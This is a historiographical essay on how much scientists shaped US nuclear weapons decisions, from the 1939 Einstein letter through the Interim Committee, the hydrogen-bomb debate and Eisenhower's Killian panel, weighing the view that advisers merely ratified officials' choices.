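# How much did scientists influence nuclear weapons decisions? The historians' debate

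## The decisions, the advisers and the historians

Scientists began advising the United States government on nuclear weapons in 1939, within a year of the discovery that a uranium atom could split. Over the following decades physicists, with a smaller number of chemists and engineers, sat on official committees, wrote secret reports and briefed presidents. Some later campaigned publicly against policies they had failed to change through private advice. Historians agree that governments consulted these scientists, but they disagree about how much the advice changed what governments did with nuclear weapons, and whether officials had usually made up their minds already and the scientists merely agreed with them.

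Most of the argument concerns American decisions, and six of them recur:

- Building the atomic bomb, 1941–1942: President Franklin Roosevelt approved a major research project and then an all-out effort, which led to the first test explosion on 16 July 1945.
- Using it, 1945: the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.
- International control, 1946: the United States proposed a world authority with a monopoly over atomic energy, the Soviet Union rejected the plan, and no agreement followed.
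- The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950: after the first Soviet atomic test, President Harry Truman ordered work on "the Super", as insiders then called it, to go ahead.
- The test ban, 1963: the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.
- Missile defence, 1972 and 1983: the two superpowers signed a treaty limiting defences against missiles, and eleven years later President Ronald Reagan announced a programme to develop new ones.

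In the summer of 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt responded by appointing a committee, but for two years it had very little staff or money and did virtually nothing. The historian James Hershberg, in an interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation (2017), called it mythology that the letter started the American project, as popular accounts often say. In his account the real push came from British physicists, who concluded that a bomb was feasible and passed their findings to American colleagues in 1941. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran Roosevelt's wartime research office, and his deputy, the chemist James Conant, then pressed for a serious investigation. The Stanford historian Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, dates Roosevelt's approval of that investigation to October 1941.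 The all-out effort did not begin until June 1942.

The attempt at international control is just as hard to date to a single year. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) follows it from 1944, when scientists and officials began to explore the idea, to 1951.

### The advisory bodies

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up the Interim Committee in early May 1945 with Truman's approval and chaired it. Three of its eight members were leaders of wartime science: Bush, Conant and the physicist Karl Compton. The rest were officials, among them James Byrnes, the future secretary of state, who represented Truman. The committee advised Stimson, who took its conclusions to the president. Accounts differ on what it was asked to do. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, Stimson wanted it to recommend the proper use of atomic weapons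 in wartime as well as a postwar policy. The official charge, as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), covers wartime controls, publicity, postwar research and legislation, but does not mention whether to use the bomb.

The committee's technical advisers were a Scientific Panel of four physicists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb: Arthur Compton (Karl's brother), Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer. They reported to the committee rather than to Truman. On 16 June, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) endorsed direct military use over the demonstration that seven Chicago scientists had just urged in the Franck Report. In the same two-page document, the physicists disclaimed any "special competence" in the political, social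 and military problems that atomic power raised.

Congress created the General Advisory Committee (GAC) in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The president appointed its nine civilian members for six-year terms, but they advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme from the army. Oppenheimer chaired the GAC from its first meeting in January 1947. Its only staff was a part-time secretary, and it depended on the commission for information and, increasingly, for the questions it considered. Its 1949 report against a crash programme for the Super reached Truman through the commissioners.

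The President's Science Advisory Committee, or PSAC, had much more direct access to the president. The historian Alex Roland recounts in the introduction to Lester's *The Papers of the President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957-1961* (1986) that Truman created a forerunner in 1951 but placed it inside the Office of Defense Mobilization, several layers of bureaucracy below him, and seldom consulted it. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Within two months President Dwight Eisenhower had moved the committee into the White House, enlarged it, and made James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, his special assistant for science.

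PSAC was meant to advise the whole federal government, and the president in particular, but ran nothing itself. According to the Eisenhower Library's *U.S. President's Science Advisory Committee* (1975), its eighteen members served fixed terms and worked through small panels. About half of the panels' studies dealt with national security. Richard Nixon disbanded the committee in 1973.

The scientists on all these bodies were insiders. They held an official role or a security clearance and advised in confidence, unlike colleagues who campaigned in public.

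### Access, ratification and influence

Access is the chance to put advice before those who decide. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had this access on 26 August 1944, when he urged Roosevelt at the White House to seek international control of atomic energy with the Soviet Union before secrecy produced an arms race. Roosevelt indicated that he agreed, and Bohr left believing he had changed policy. The next month Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to keep excluding the Soviet Union and to have Bohr watched in case he leaked secrets. Bernstein found no sign that Roosevelt had acted on the conversation or pursued the idea with any associate, and attributed the president's warmth to a habit of "genial deception".

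Ratification is advice that endorses a choice officials have already made or would have made anyway. It can be sincere and expert, and officials may find it very useful. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, later said that the purpose of the Interim Committee was "not so much to obtain its advice" as to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. (The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes the remark. Groves was hardly a neutral witness on the value of civilian advisers.)

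Scientists' advice influenced a decision if the decision, its timing or its terms would have been different without it. Any claim of influence is therefore a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened without the advice, and historians cannot simply look that up in the minutes.

Suppose a defence minister has privately promised a shipyard the order for a new warship and found the money for it. Before announcing the order, the minister asks the navy's chief engineer whether the ship is a good idea, and she argues that it is. The minister then announces the ship and cites her advice. A historian who opened the file fifty years later would find her memorandum dated the day before the decision. Although the minister heard and followed her advice, it made no difference, because the same ship would have sailed on the same date without it. If she had persuaded the minister to wait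 a year for better engines, she would have influenced the timing and the terms, but not whether to build the ship.

How much influence the engineer had depends on whether her advice is compared with silence or with the opposite advice. The minister might have gone ahead if she had said nothing, yet cancelled the ship if she had warned that the hull would crack. Historians do not always make clear which comparison they mean.

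### The historians and their records

The conclusions each writer could reach depended a good deal on which government files were open at the time. Robert Gilpin, a political scientist, published *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* in 1962, when the test-ban talks were still under way and most of the government's papers were secret, so he worked largely from the public record.

Herbert York wrote about nuclear weapons decisions as a participant. Roland, in Lester's volume, relates that York, a physicist, was the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, sat on PSAC, became the first chief scientist of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, and then took charge of all defence research and engineering. York's *Race to Oblivion* (1970) draws on those years. His book on the hydrogen bomb, *The Advisors* (1976), also draws on the GAC's 1949 report, which was declassified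 by then.

Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein, academic historians with no part in the decisions, were among the first independent scholars to study the wartime documents in depth. For *A World Destroyed* (1975), Sherwin used the first batch of Atomic Energy Commission records on the war years and newly opened British files. Hershberg, Sherwin's former student, recalled in Passport (2022) that the commission's official historians had access to such records for their 1962 volume, while scholars without clearance did not. Bernstein's 1975 article draws on Stimson's diary, the Manhattan Project's files and the records of Bush's research office. According to Walker's *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, both historians held that the Truman administration dropped the bomb mainly to end the war quickly, and that leverage over the Soviet Union was a secondary attraction.

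McGeorge Bundy had been closer to power than any of them. He helped Stimson write his memoirs, served as secretary to Oppenheimer's 1952 panel on arms policy, and was national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. A review in the New York Review of Books describes his *Danger and Survival* (1988) as a history based on archives for Roosevelt, Truman and Eisenhower, and on his own experience for Kennedy. Stimson's memoirs are among the standard statements of the official defence of Hiroshima, yet forty years later Bundy thought the government had started discussing the bomb too late and kept the discussion too narrow.

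Gregg Herken, a historian at the Smithsonian's air and space museum, covered the longest period. His *Cardinal Choices* (2000), first published in 1992, runs from the atomic bomb to President Clinton's science advisers. When he wrote it, PSAC's records from the Eisenhower years were open to researchers, except those still classified. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, added the Soviet side in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), using archives and interviews that became available as the Soviet Union opened up and then collapsed.

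Alex Wellerstein, a historian of science, is the most recent of the eight. Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, had sources that Sherwin and Bernstein lacked in 1975, including Truman's Potsdam conference diary and his letters to his wife, which were not published until the 1980s. Earlier historians asked why Truman decided to drop the bomb, but Wellerstein asks whether he made a decision at all, since the project he inherited was "essentially self-sustaining", a phrase quoted by Ross (2026) in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, and he was not asked for his input.

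### Four views, and why the decision matters

This work has produced four broad views. The first is that officials made the decisions and scientists then endorsed them; much of the evidence for it concerns 1945 and comes from Sherwin and Bernstein. The second is that scientists' influence depended on the president, so advice of the same quality counted for a great deal under Eisenhower and little under Nixon. The third, a darker view that York did much to establish, is that scientists and engineers mostly drove the arms race themselves by pressing new weapons on governments. The fourth, associated with Evangelista, is that scientists exerted their influence outside official committees, through the ideas they spread, their public campaigns and their contacts with Soviet colleagues.

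These views conflict less than they appear to, because they are based on different decisions. In 1941 the government could learn only from scientists that a bomb was possible. Bush, Conant, Arthur Compton and Lawrence urged the project on, and it is hard to see how Roosevelt could have approved it without such advice. In 1945 the same four men sat on the Interim Committee or its Scientific Panel. By then the project had cost about two billion dollars, and combat use had become, in Bernstein's words, "an operating assumption". The advisers had, if anything, gained in standing since 1941, but their advice had less chance of changing the result.

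PSAC's record varies in the same way, even under a single president. In 1958 Eisenhower acted on its advice when he proposed a civilian space agency. Roland judges that the same trusted scientists made little tangible progress on arms control, partly because they could not agree on whether a test ban could be verified.

Sweeping verdicts therefore need care. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko wrote that after 1944 the scientists' effect on American policy about the bomb "had become inconsequential". A review of their book, published on Not Even Past, objects that American and Soviet scientists were meeting in Geneva as early as 1955, and cites Evangelista. But a meeting shows at most that scientists had access, and the objection would need evidence that it changed a decision. Craig and Radchenko were writing about the origins of the Cold War, and they may well be right about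 those years. Whether their claim also holds for the treaty of 1963 has to be judged on separate evidence.

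## The view that officials decided and scientists ratified

The best evidence that scientists merely endorsed what officials had already decided comes from the last two years of the Second World War. Martin Sherwin made this argument in the *American Historical Review* in October 1973 and at greater length in *A World Destroyed* two years later. Bernstein reached a similar position in articles of 1974 and 1975. Both were writing about the bomb's part in the origins of the Cold War, and they discussed scientists because a few had unsuccessfully urged a different policy towards the Soviet Union during the war.

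### What Truman inherited

Bernstein counts four policies that Truman inherited when Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945: to build the bomb, to make Britain a partner, to keep the Soviet Union out, and to block international control. Roosevelt and his advisers had also assumed from the start, with rare doubts, that the bomb was a legitimate weapon. In October 1942 Stimson told Groves to produce it as early as possible to end the war. By 1944 officials were writing about what would happen after the bomb was used, and they treated its use as the only likely outcome.

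Truman had been only vaguely aware that the project existed. He kept Roosevelt's advisers and believed he was carrying out Roosevelt's wishes. He also had to consider how voters would react if they learned that he had shared such an expensive weapon with the Soviet Union. When Stimson briefed him on 25 April, the two men discussed Russia and postwar policy, but neither asked whether to use the bomb on Japan. On this account, the physicists who joined the discussion in May were advising on the details of a policy that was two and a half years old.

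In Bernstein's account, Truman was legally free to change course but lacked the confidence and the incentive. Bernstein suggests that policymakers would probably have reconsidered if using the bomb had seemed likely to damage American aims after the war. Truman might also have reversed the policy of excluding the Soviet Union if Roosevelt's advisers had pleaded with him to do so, or had told him that Roosevelt was about to reverse it himself.

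Sherwin traced the link between the bomb and diplomacy to 1943. According to a review of *A World Destroyed* in The New York Review of Books, he portrayed Roosevelt as concealing his doubts about Soviet cooperation and Truman as explicitly basing policy on those doubts. Sherwin also agreed with Bernstein that policymakers "never seriously questioned the assumption that the bomb should be used".

### Bohr, Bush and Conant in 1944

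When advisers and officials wanted the same thing, historians cannot tell from the outcome which of them produced it. They can learn more from disagreements, and there were several during the war. In 1943 Bush and Conant opposed a closer atomic alliance with Britain, partly because they feared it would make international control with Russia impossible. Roosevelt signed the alliance agreement at Quebec that August anyway.

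Bohr's approach to Roosevelt the following year is the best-known case. He went through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and old friend of Roosevelt's, who had found out about the project on his own. According to Bernstein, Frankfurter spent an hour and a half in April 1944 explaining Bohr's reasoning to the president. Bohr thought Soviet scientists could build a bomb without American help, so secrecy would embitter relations without preserving a monopoly. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet government that the project existed. Roosevelt said the problem "worried him to death", and he authorised a message telling London that he was eager to explore safeguards.

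Churchill rudely rebuffed Bohr in May, and Bohr's friendly talk with Roosevelt in August came to nothing. On 19 September, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two leaders signed a short confidential record, or aide-mémoire, that rejected the idea of telling the world about the project to seek an agreement on its control.

Some historians think that Roosevelt was sincere with Bohr and reversed himself at Hyde Park. If so, Bohr had some influence for a few weeks and then lost it. Bernstein replies that Roosevelt had been keeping the Soviet Union out since 1942. In June 1944, between his talks with Frankfurter and with Bohr, Roosevelt agreed with Churchill to seek control of the world's uranium and thorium ores. These actions are stronger evidence of his intentions than a few sympathetic remarks.

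Bush had more access to Roosevelt than Bohr did but fared little better. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records that Roosevelt called Bush to the White House three days after Hyde Park without saying why. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, was there. Roosevelt described his plans for Anglo-American relations after the war, and Bush felt unable to argue for a different American policy in front of a British official. Roosevelt also did not tell him about the aide-mémoire.

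The next day Bush wrote a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), conceding that the two of them were "not the normal advisers of the President" on international relations and that nobody had asked for their views. He wanted the normal advisers to insist on being heard. On 25 September he saw Stimson, and another *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) describes their conversation. Bush said that an Anglo-American monopoly might drive Russia into a secret effort of its own and lead to a clash in perhaps twenty years, and that complete scientific exchange among all countries would reduce the danger. Stimson largely agreed, but he doubted that anyone could hold Roosevelt's attention long enough to explain the argument. He thought they should try, even if they did no more than "make the record complete".

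Bush offered to draft something with Conant, and on 30 September they sent Stimson two memoranda. One listed the main points about the future international handling of atomic bombs, and the other described the weapons' military potential and argued for an international exchange of information. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989), a history of the American decisions on the hydrogen bomb, Bush and Conant hoped the prospect of this far larger weapon would persuade Stimson and Roosevelt to consider international control.

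On 31 December 1944, Stimson told Roosevelt that it was too early to share the atomic secret with Russia and that the United States should first get something in return. Roosevelt said he thought he agreed. At their last meeting, on 15 March 1945, Roosevelt acknowledged that he would have to choose between secrecy and international control, but he died four weeks later without having chosen.

No scientists in the country were better placed to influence policy than Bush and Conant. They saw the secretary of war in person and raised the issue ten months before Hiroshima. If their advice could not change the policy, lack of access can hardly have been the reason.

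### The letter of 17 August 1945

The Scientific Panel's advice allows something close to a controlled comparison, because the same four physicists gave the same officials welcome advice in June 1945 and unwelcome advice in August. In June they endorsed military use of the bomb. They also recommended a programme of postwar research, whose first item was work on the thermonuclear reactions that would power a hydrogen bomb, and said that a federal budget of a billion dollars a year for atomic energy "seems appropriate".

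Eight days after Nagasaki, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) struck a different tone in *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*, telling Stimson that they expected much more powerful weapons to follow and knew of no adequate defence against them. They could not promise that the United States would stay ahead, or that staying ahead would protect it. They wrote that its safety could rest "only on making future wars impossible", and unanimously urged the government to take whatever international steps that required.

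The scientists reached unanimity only after writing competing drafts. Herken prints these in the notes to chapter eight of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, his history of Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Edward Teller, the physicist who pressed hardest for the hydrogen bomb. In his draft, Oppenheimer doubted that even greatly strengthening America's atomic position could help to end war. Lawrence proposed saying that the country must stockpile bombs and continue intensive development, and that it could probably keep its supremacy for some years. The final letter mentioned neither stockpiling nor supremacy.

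George Harrison, Stimson's assistant, also relayed a message from Oppenheimer that the scientists would prefer not to build the "superbomb" unless the government ordered it on grounds of national policy. Byrnes, now secretary of state, had heard it by 18 August and was unmoved. He had told the Interim Committee on 31 May that the country should push ahead as fast as possible with production and research. He was due to meet his Soviet counterpart in London in September, and Stimson noted in his diary that Byrnes looked forward to having the bomb "in his pocket".

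So the officials accepted the June advice and set aside the August advice, although both came from the same physicists through the same channel. The comparison is imperfect, because endorsing the use of a bomb is a narrower matter than ending war, and because the August letter gave Byrnes a reason to carry on by describing the superbomb's technical prospects as "quite favorable". Still, the letter reached Byrnes, the official who mattered, within a day, and he did not change his mind.

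In late September the panel went further and advised against developing the hydrogen bomb at all. Arthur Compton told Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, that its members would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won with it. The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos nevertheless kept a small group working on the bomb, and in April 1946 a conference there concluded that it could probably be built. Progress was too slow for Teller, who left for Chicago, but Galison and Bernstein link the slow pace to the laboratory's reduced staff and resources, not to the panel's advice.

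### How the physicists' views moved with policy

Bernstein's 1988 article "Four Physicists and the Bomb" follows the four panel members from 1945 to 1950. His 1989 work with the historian of science Peter Galison covers the same years and undermines the familiar picture of two fixed camps, one led by Oppenheimer and the other by Teller. Of the main participants, only Teller held a steady position.

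Oppenheimer and Fermi had recommended postwar work on the hydrogen bomb in the autumn of 1944, a year before the panel opposed it. By early 1947, after the talks on international control had failed, Fermi was urging the work again. Oppenheimer objected rather weakly at a GAC meeting that February and came round when his colleagues overrode him. Compton, who had preferred defeat to winning with the weapon, believed by 1947 or 1948 that it "should first be in our hands". Lawrence, who had also opposed the bomb in 1945, campaigned vigorously for it in 1949.

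These shifts roughly track the government's movement from wartime urgency, through a brief interest in international control, to open rivalry with the Soviet Union. Galison and Bernstein attribute the changes of 1947 and 1948 to the Cold War, which was pushing officials in the same direction, so the physicists and their employers may have changed their minds together without either leading the other. The physicists also broke with policy twice, in September 1945 and again in October 1949, when Oppenheimer, Fermi and Conant opposed the hydrogen bomb. Officials went ahead both times, the second time on Truman's order. These disagreements are better evidence for the ratification view than the years of agreement, because they show what officials did when the advice was unwelcome.

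### How advice turns into endorsement

This can happen without officials being cynical or scientists being servile. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel studied the American advisory system and described how it ordinarily works in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, a chapter of their 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*. Officials, they observed, need advisers for political as well as scientific judgement, because the evidence on a hard question is never complete. Officials therefore tend to choose scientists who share their outlook.

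Primack and von Hippel cite Anne Cahn's study of the later dispute over missile defence. She found that, with very few exceptions, the only presidential science advisers who supported deployment also advised the Defense Department, and the only Pentagon panel members who opposed it also advised the president. Her finding does not show whether officials picked scientists who agreed with them or the scientists absorbed the views of the office they served.

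The Interim Committee fits the pattern. Bernstein notes that only one member, Under-Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, eventually endorsed an explicit advance warning to Japan. With one possible exception, Bard was the only member who had not known about the bomb before his appointment, so past work on the project had not committed him to it.

Officials also decide what to ask and when to discuss the answer. The committee's members discussed how to use the bomb and drafted statements for release afterwards, because nobody had asked them whether to use it. In July Bush and Conant submitted a proposal for scientific exchange with Russia through the United Nations. The committee postponed discussing it until after that month's Allied summit at Potsdam, when all its members could attend. The *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting*, published by Atomic Archive, record that Bush and Conant agreed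 to the delay. The summit ended four days before the attack on Hiroshima. Because the advisers consented, a postponement like this does not appear in the record as rejected advice.

Secrecy limited what scientists knew and how well they could organize. Groves divided the project into sealed compartments and, until the last year of the war, forbade general discussion of policy among its scattered leaders. Sherwin thought this largely explained why scientists who wanted an approach to Russia never formed a united front. Bush and Conant argued against the Hyde Park agreement without having seen its terms. Even Stimson's staff lacked the text until late June 1945, because someone had misfiled the American copy under the misleading code name "Tube Alloys". According to Bernstein, the physicists who endorsed military use did not know that the invasion of Japan was not due until November.

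Secrecy also constrained scientists against their wishes. When Einstein learned that Bohr had failed to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill, he suggested that the two of them inform leading scientists in the key countries. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that Bohr refused because he felt they should respect wartime security. An insider who fails to persuade officials in private can seldom take the argument elsewhere without giving up the access that gave him a hearing.

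After making a decision, officials can cite the advice they received to defend it. In a 1947 magazine article defending the bombing, Stimson implied that the Interim Committee had carefully considered whether to use the weapon, which Bernstein calls false. Primack and von Hippel found the same practice in peacetime. William Magruder, defending the government's plan for a supersonic airliner, first cited "the considered opinion of the scientific authorities" that the plane would not harm the environment. When that stopped working, he appointed new and more cooperative committees.

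*The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* documents legitimation at length but does not claim that all advisory committees work this way. It includes a case, unrelated to weapons, in which President Kennedy was not using a panel to endorse a decision he had already made. In June 1962 the *New Yorker* serialised *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book on the damage done by pesticides. Richard Garwin, a physicist on PSAC, handed out copies at the next meeting and pressed for an inquiry. After eight months, the resulting panel called for the eventual elimination of persistent toxic pesticides, advice that Kennedy was not getting from the Department of Agriculture. By the time he published the report in May 1963, he had already asked the agencies to carry it out. The department had still sprayed Norfolk, Virginia, on schedule over the panel's vigorous objections, and commercial misuse continued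 for years.

### What would count against the view

A historian who holds this view too firmly can make any outcome fit it. If officials followed the advice, the historian can say they had already made up their minds, and if they ignored it, that the scientists had no power. To avoid this, the historian can use papers written before the advice arrived to establish what officials meant to do. If they changed course afterwards, that counts against the view, unless something else explains the change.

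The Interim Committee made such a change in June 1945. On 18 and 31 May Bush and Conant had argued for telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. They estimated that Soviet scientists could build one in about four years. Groves said twenty, Byrnes sided with Groves, and the committee voted for secrecy. On 6 June Stimson told Truman that there should be no disclosure until the first bomb had fallen on Japan. On 21 June, with Byrnes present, the committee reversed itself. Stimson then changed his own position and took the new recommendation to the president. Bernstein credits the pleas of Bush and Conant, with support from the Scientific Panel.

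The episode fits badly with Bernstein's remark that Roosevelt's old advisers never pleaded for a reversal of policy. Two of them pleaded for disclosure and later talks, though not for a wartime partnership, and they changed what the committee recommended. The minutes also record a second reason for the change, that general information about the project would soon be public anyway. The two advisers had much less effect on what Truman did. The committee advised him to speak only "if suitable opportunity arose", and at Potsdam he told Stalin of a powerful new weapon but did not call it atomic or raise the question of control.

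Bush's own papers complicate the claim that nobody questioned the assumption that the bomb would be used. At a White House meeting on 22 September 1944, Roosevelt asked whether the United States should use the bomb against Japan or only threaten to, after a full-scale test at home. According to Bush's memorandum of the following day, he replied that the matter deserved careful discussion but could wait for quite a time, and Roosevelt agreed. Bernstein found no reliable sign that Roosevelt ever took it up again. The question may have been idle talk, but if Roosevelt's doubt was real, a scientist's advice helped to leave the assumption unchallenged. A historian looking only for scientists whose dissent failed would miss this kind of influence.

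Sherwin believed that the United States could have avoided the arms race by confiding in the Soviet Union during the war, and he blamed Groves's compartmentalization for keeping apart the scientists who wanted this. But if a united front of scientists could have changed Roosevelt's policy, that policy was less fixed than the rest of Sherwin's book implies. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the policy was too fixed for unity to have helped, and called Sherwin's alternative little more than "a retrospective pious hope".

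The ratification view is hardest to reconcile with advice that officials first resisted and later took up. In 1944 Roosevelt rejected Bohr's proposal for international control. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* of 11 September 1945, Stimson (1945) recalled his earlier worry about sharing the bomb with a police state and explained why he now favoured approaching Moscow. The following year the United States formally proposed an international authority, based on a plan that Oppenheimer had helped to write.

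Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that officials ignored Bohr's advice on timing. He wanted to approach the Soviet Union while the bomb was still a wartime secret, but Truman's government did so only after using it on two cities. Officials dropped the part of the advice that Bohr thought essential and took up the rest when it suited them. The terms of the 1946 proposal are harder for defenders to explain. To call the proposal ratification, a historian would have to show that officials would have produced something like it without the scientists. The wartime record is evidence against this, because Bohr, Bush and Conant were pressing for international control while Roosevelt was still signing agreements against it.

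## The view that influence depended on a president who wanted advice

In October 1941 Roosevelt approved a serious investigation of the atomic bomb, largely on Vannevar Bush's advice. Three years later he did not tell Bush what he had just agreed with Churchill about controlling the bomb. The view that officials decided and scientists ratified fits the second episode much better than the first. Herken's *Cardinal Choices* accounts for both by describing how scientists' influence rose when presidents sought their advice and fell when presidents resisted or ignored it. Herken concluded that the record suggests the question "Who advises?" is "hardly less important than that of 'Who governs?'"

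Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had served on PSAC, reviewed the book for *Physics Today* and saw a different pattern in it, a "gradual erosion" in the impact of science advice. If influence depends on who is president, the next one can restore it, but temperament alone cannot explain a decline under one president after another.

McGeorge Bundy similarly argued in a 1982 essay in the New York Review of Books that analysis of nuclear questions "will seldom be more searching than what a president requires", and even undertakes for himself. His main example was the hydrogen bomb, where he thought nobody had offered Truman a promising alternative. When serious scientists held three views, he wrote, the president should understand all three. He found better examples mostly under Eisenhower and under Kennedy, whom he had served. He went further in *Danger and Survival*, where, according to the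 same magazine's review, he blamed American mistakes above all on the style or character of several presidents. The review also quotes his description of Truman as "not an initiator but a chooser", who waited for choices to reach him.

Bundy was writing about the quality of the analysis and Herken about its effect, and good analysis can fail to affect decisions. A president can demand a searching study and then reject it. Advisers can also keep supplying such studies to a White House that would rather not have them, as PSAC did under Nixon.

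### Rival schools among the scientists

Presidents could choose whom to listen to because the scientists disagreed. In *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, Gilpin (1962) followed this conflict from the end of the war and sorted the scientists into three schools. The control school, which included the chemist Linus Pauling, put international control of nuclear weapons before everything else. Charles Ferguson, president of the Federation of American Scientists, traces the school's origins to the Franck Report in the federation's essay on the book, which has the same title.

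Gilpin called the second school finite containment. Oppenheimer belonged to it, and the physicist Hans Bethe later did too. They accepted that the United States needed nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union, but they kept looking for an agreement and were reluctant to press for ever more powerful bombs. Teller and Lawrence, in the infinite containment school, thought the arms race would continue until the two countries settled the political quarrel behind it, and that the United States had to keep building weapons until then.

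These groups were looser than their labels suggest. Levine noted in *Mixing Science with Politics*, his review of the book, that almost all the scientists supported the American plan for international control in 1946. Lawrence came to support the hydrogen bomb only after 1945.

Gilpin's more lasting argument was that nobody can in practice separate technical analysis from political choice, so a scientist who advises a government speaks partly as an expert and partly as a well-informed citizen. Levine agreed, but complained that Gilpin had not applied the point to himself, since he sympathised more with Teller on the test ban yet presented his position as fact. If Gilpin was right, a president who chose Bethe over Teller as an adviser was also choosing a policy. Gilpin wanted governments to set scientists with opposing views against each other. He also favoured contracted studies, in which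 experts from inside and outside government worked together for several months on a broad problem.

### The decision to build the bomb, 1939–1941

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Europe, drafted the letter that Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. Officials had paid little attention to the refugee scientists, and in Herken's account, Szilard used Einstein's prestige to reach Roosevelt. The letter did get his attention. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962) stated flatly that the American bomb programme resulted from the letter, the claim that Hershberg called mythology.

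The committee that Roosevelt appointed in response to the letter, under Lyman Briggs of the National Bureau of Standards, obtained only $6,000 for early experiments. The letter also did not win Szilard lasting attention from officials. By 1942 they were ignoring his argument that the scientists who had started the work had a responsibility to see that the bomb was used properly.

The decisive evidence came from Britain, independently of Einstein. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need pounds rather than tons of uranium-235, the rarer and more easily split form of the metal. The British government asked a group of physicists, the MAUD Committee, to examine the idea. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible, that about 25 pounds of material might be enough, and that material for the first bomb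 could be ready by the end of 1943.

Bush had doubted until then that a bomb could be ready in time for the war. He ran a research office that reported directly to the president, although Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, quotes the physicist Isidor Rabi's recollection that no American scientist had access to Roosevelt, and calls it accurate. On 9 October 1941 Bush took the British conclusions to Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace. Roosevelt told him to find out whether the bomb could be made and at what cost, and to come back before starting construction. The president also restricted discussion of policy to a handful of people, including Bush and Conant.

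A theory based on presidents' willingness to listen leaves out most of what changed between Einstein's approach to Roosevelt in 1939 and Bush's in 1941. Roosevelt was no more receptive by temperament in 1941, but the advice was better. Einstein could tell him only that a bomb was conceivable. By 1941 Bush could report that a competent committee expected one during the war, and he had an organisation that could do the work. The war had also come much closer.

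The case for influence is still strong, because officials had no policy on fission for the scientists to simply endorse. The scientists' effect on timing was probably just as important. If the project had started six months later, it would probably have produced its first bomb in 1946, after the planned date for the invasion of Japan.

Influential advice can still be wrong. In the New York Review of Books, Bundy called Roosevelt's 1941 order to Bush a "lonely decision", spurred by false fear of what Hitler might be trying to do. The scientists who provided the physics had also raised this fear, because they had enormous respect for the colleagues who had stayed in Germany.

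### The Killian panel, 1954–1955

Eisenhower had his first important discussion with his scientific advisers on 27 March 1954. They belonged to PSAC's forerunner, which Truman had seldom consulted. According to Rigden, its members had nearly resigned together but stayed to see whether Eisenhower would make better use of them. The Soviet Union had tested a device with some thermonuclear fuel the previous August, and an American hydrogen bomb test early in 1954 had been far more powerful than expected. Eisenhower wanted to know what science and technology could do for national security.

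The scientists largely wrote their own terms of reference. MIT dates Eisenhower's request to 1953 and says that Killian gathered a group of leading scientists within weeks, and that the group proposed a three-part study. Their commission was remarkably open compared with the Interim Committee's, and the study was close to the kind that Gilpin later recommended.

According to Garwin (2012), in *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee*, Killian then chaired a 42-member Technological Capabilities Panel, whose report of 17 March 1955 covered surprise attack, American offensive power and intelligence. Garwin credits the panel with speeding up intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. Edwin Land, the inventor of instant photography, led its intelligence group, to which Garwin traces three reconnaissance systems: the U-2 spy plane, the much faster aircraft that became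 the SR-71, and the CORONA satellites, which dropped their film back to earth.

Garwin is a sympathetic source, since he sat on PSAC for eight years and on Land's later intelligence panel from 1960 to 1973, and was partly describing the work of colleagues. The panel also contributed much more to some of the programmes on his list than to others.

The air force was already working on an intercontinental missile when Killian's panel asked the National Security Council to recognise "the present Air Force program" as a national effort of the highest priority, in a recommendation reprinted by the Air Force Historical Foundation. Another scientific group, under the mathematician John von Neumann, had studied whether such a missile was feasible; a guide to Killian's oral history at the Eisenhower Library (1993) lists that study among the subjects he discussed. Killian's panel can therefore be credited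 with some influence over the missile's priority and pace, shared with von Neumann's group and with the air force officers who wanted the missile anyway.

The U-2 is a better case. Lockheed offered the design to the air force, which turned it down in June 1954. Land's group took it up that summer, and in November Land and Killian persuaded Eisenhower to have the Central Intelligence Agency build it. The air force was backing other high-altitude aircraft, and the United States would probably have tried to photograph the Soviet Union from the air anyway. But the scientists changed which aircraft flew and who controlled it, and probably how soon the flights began.

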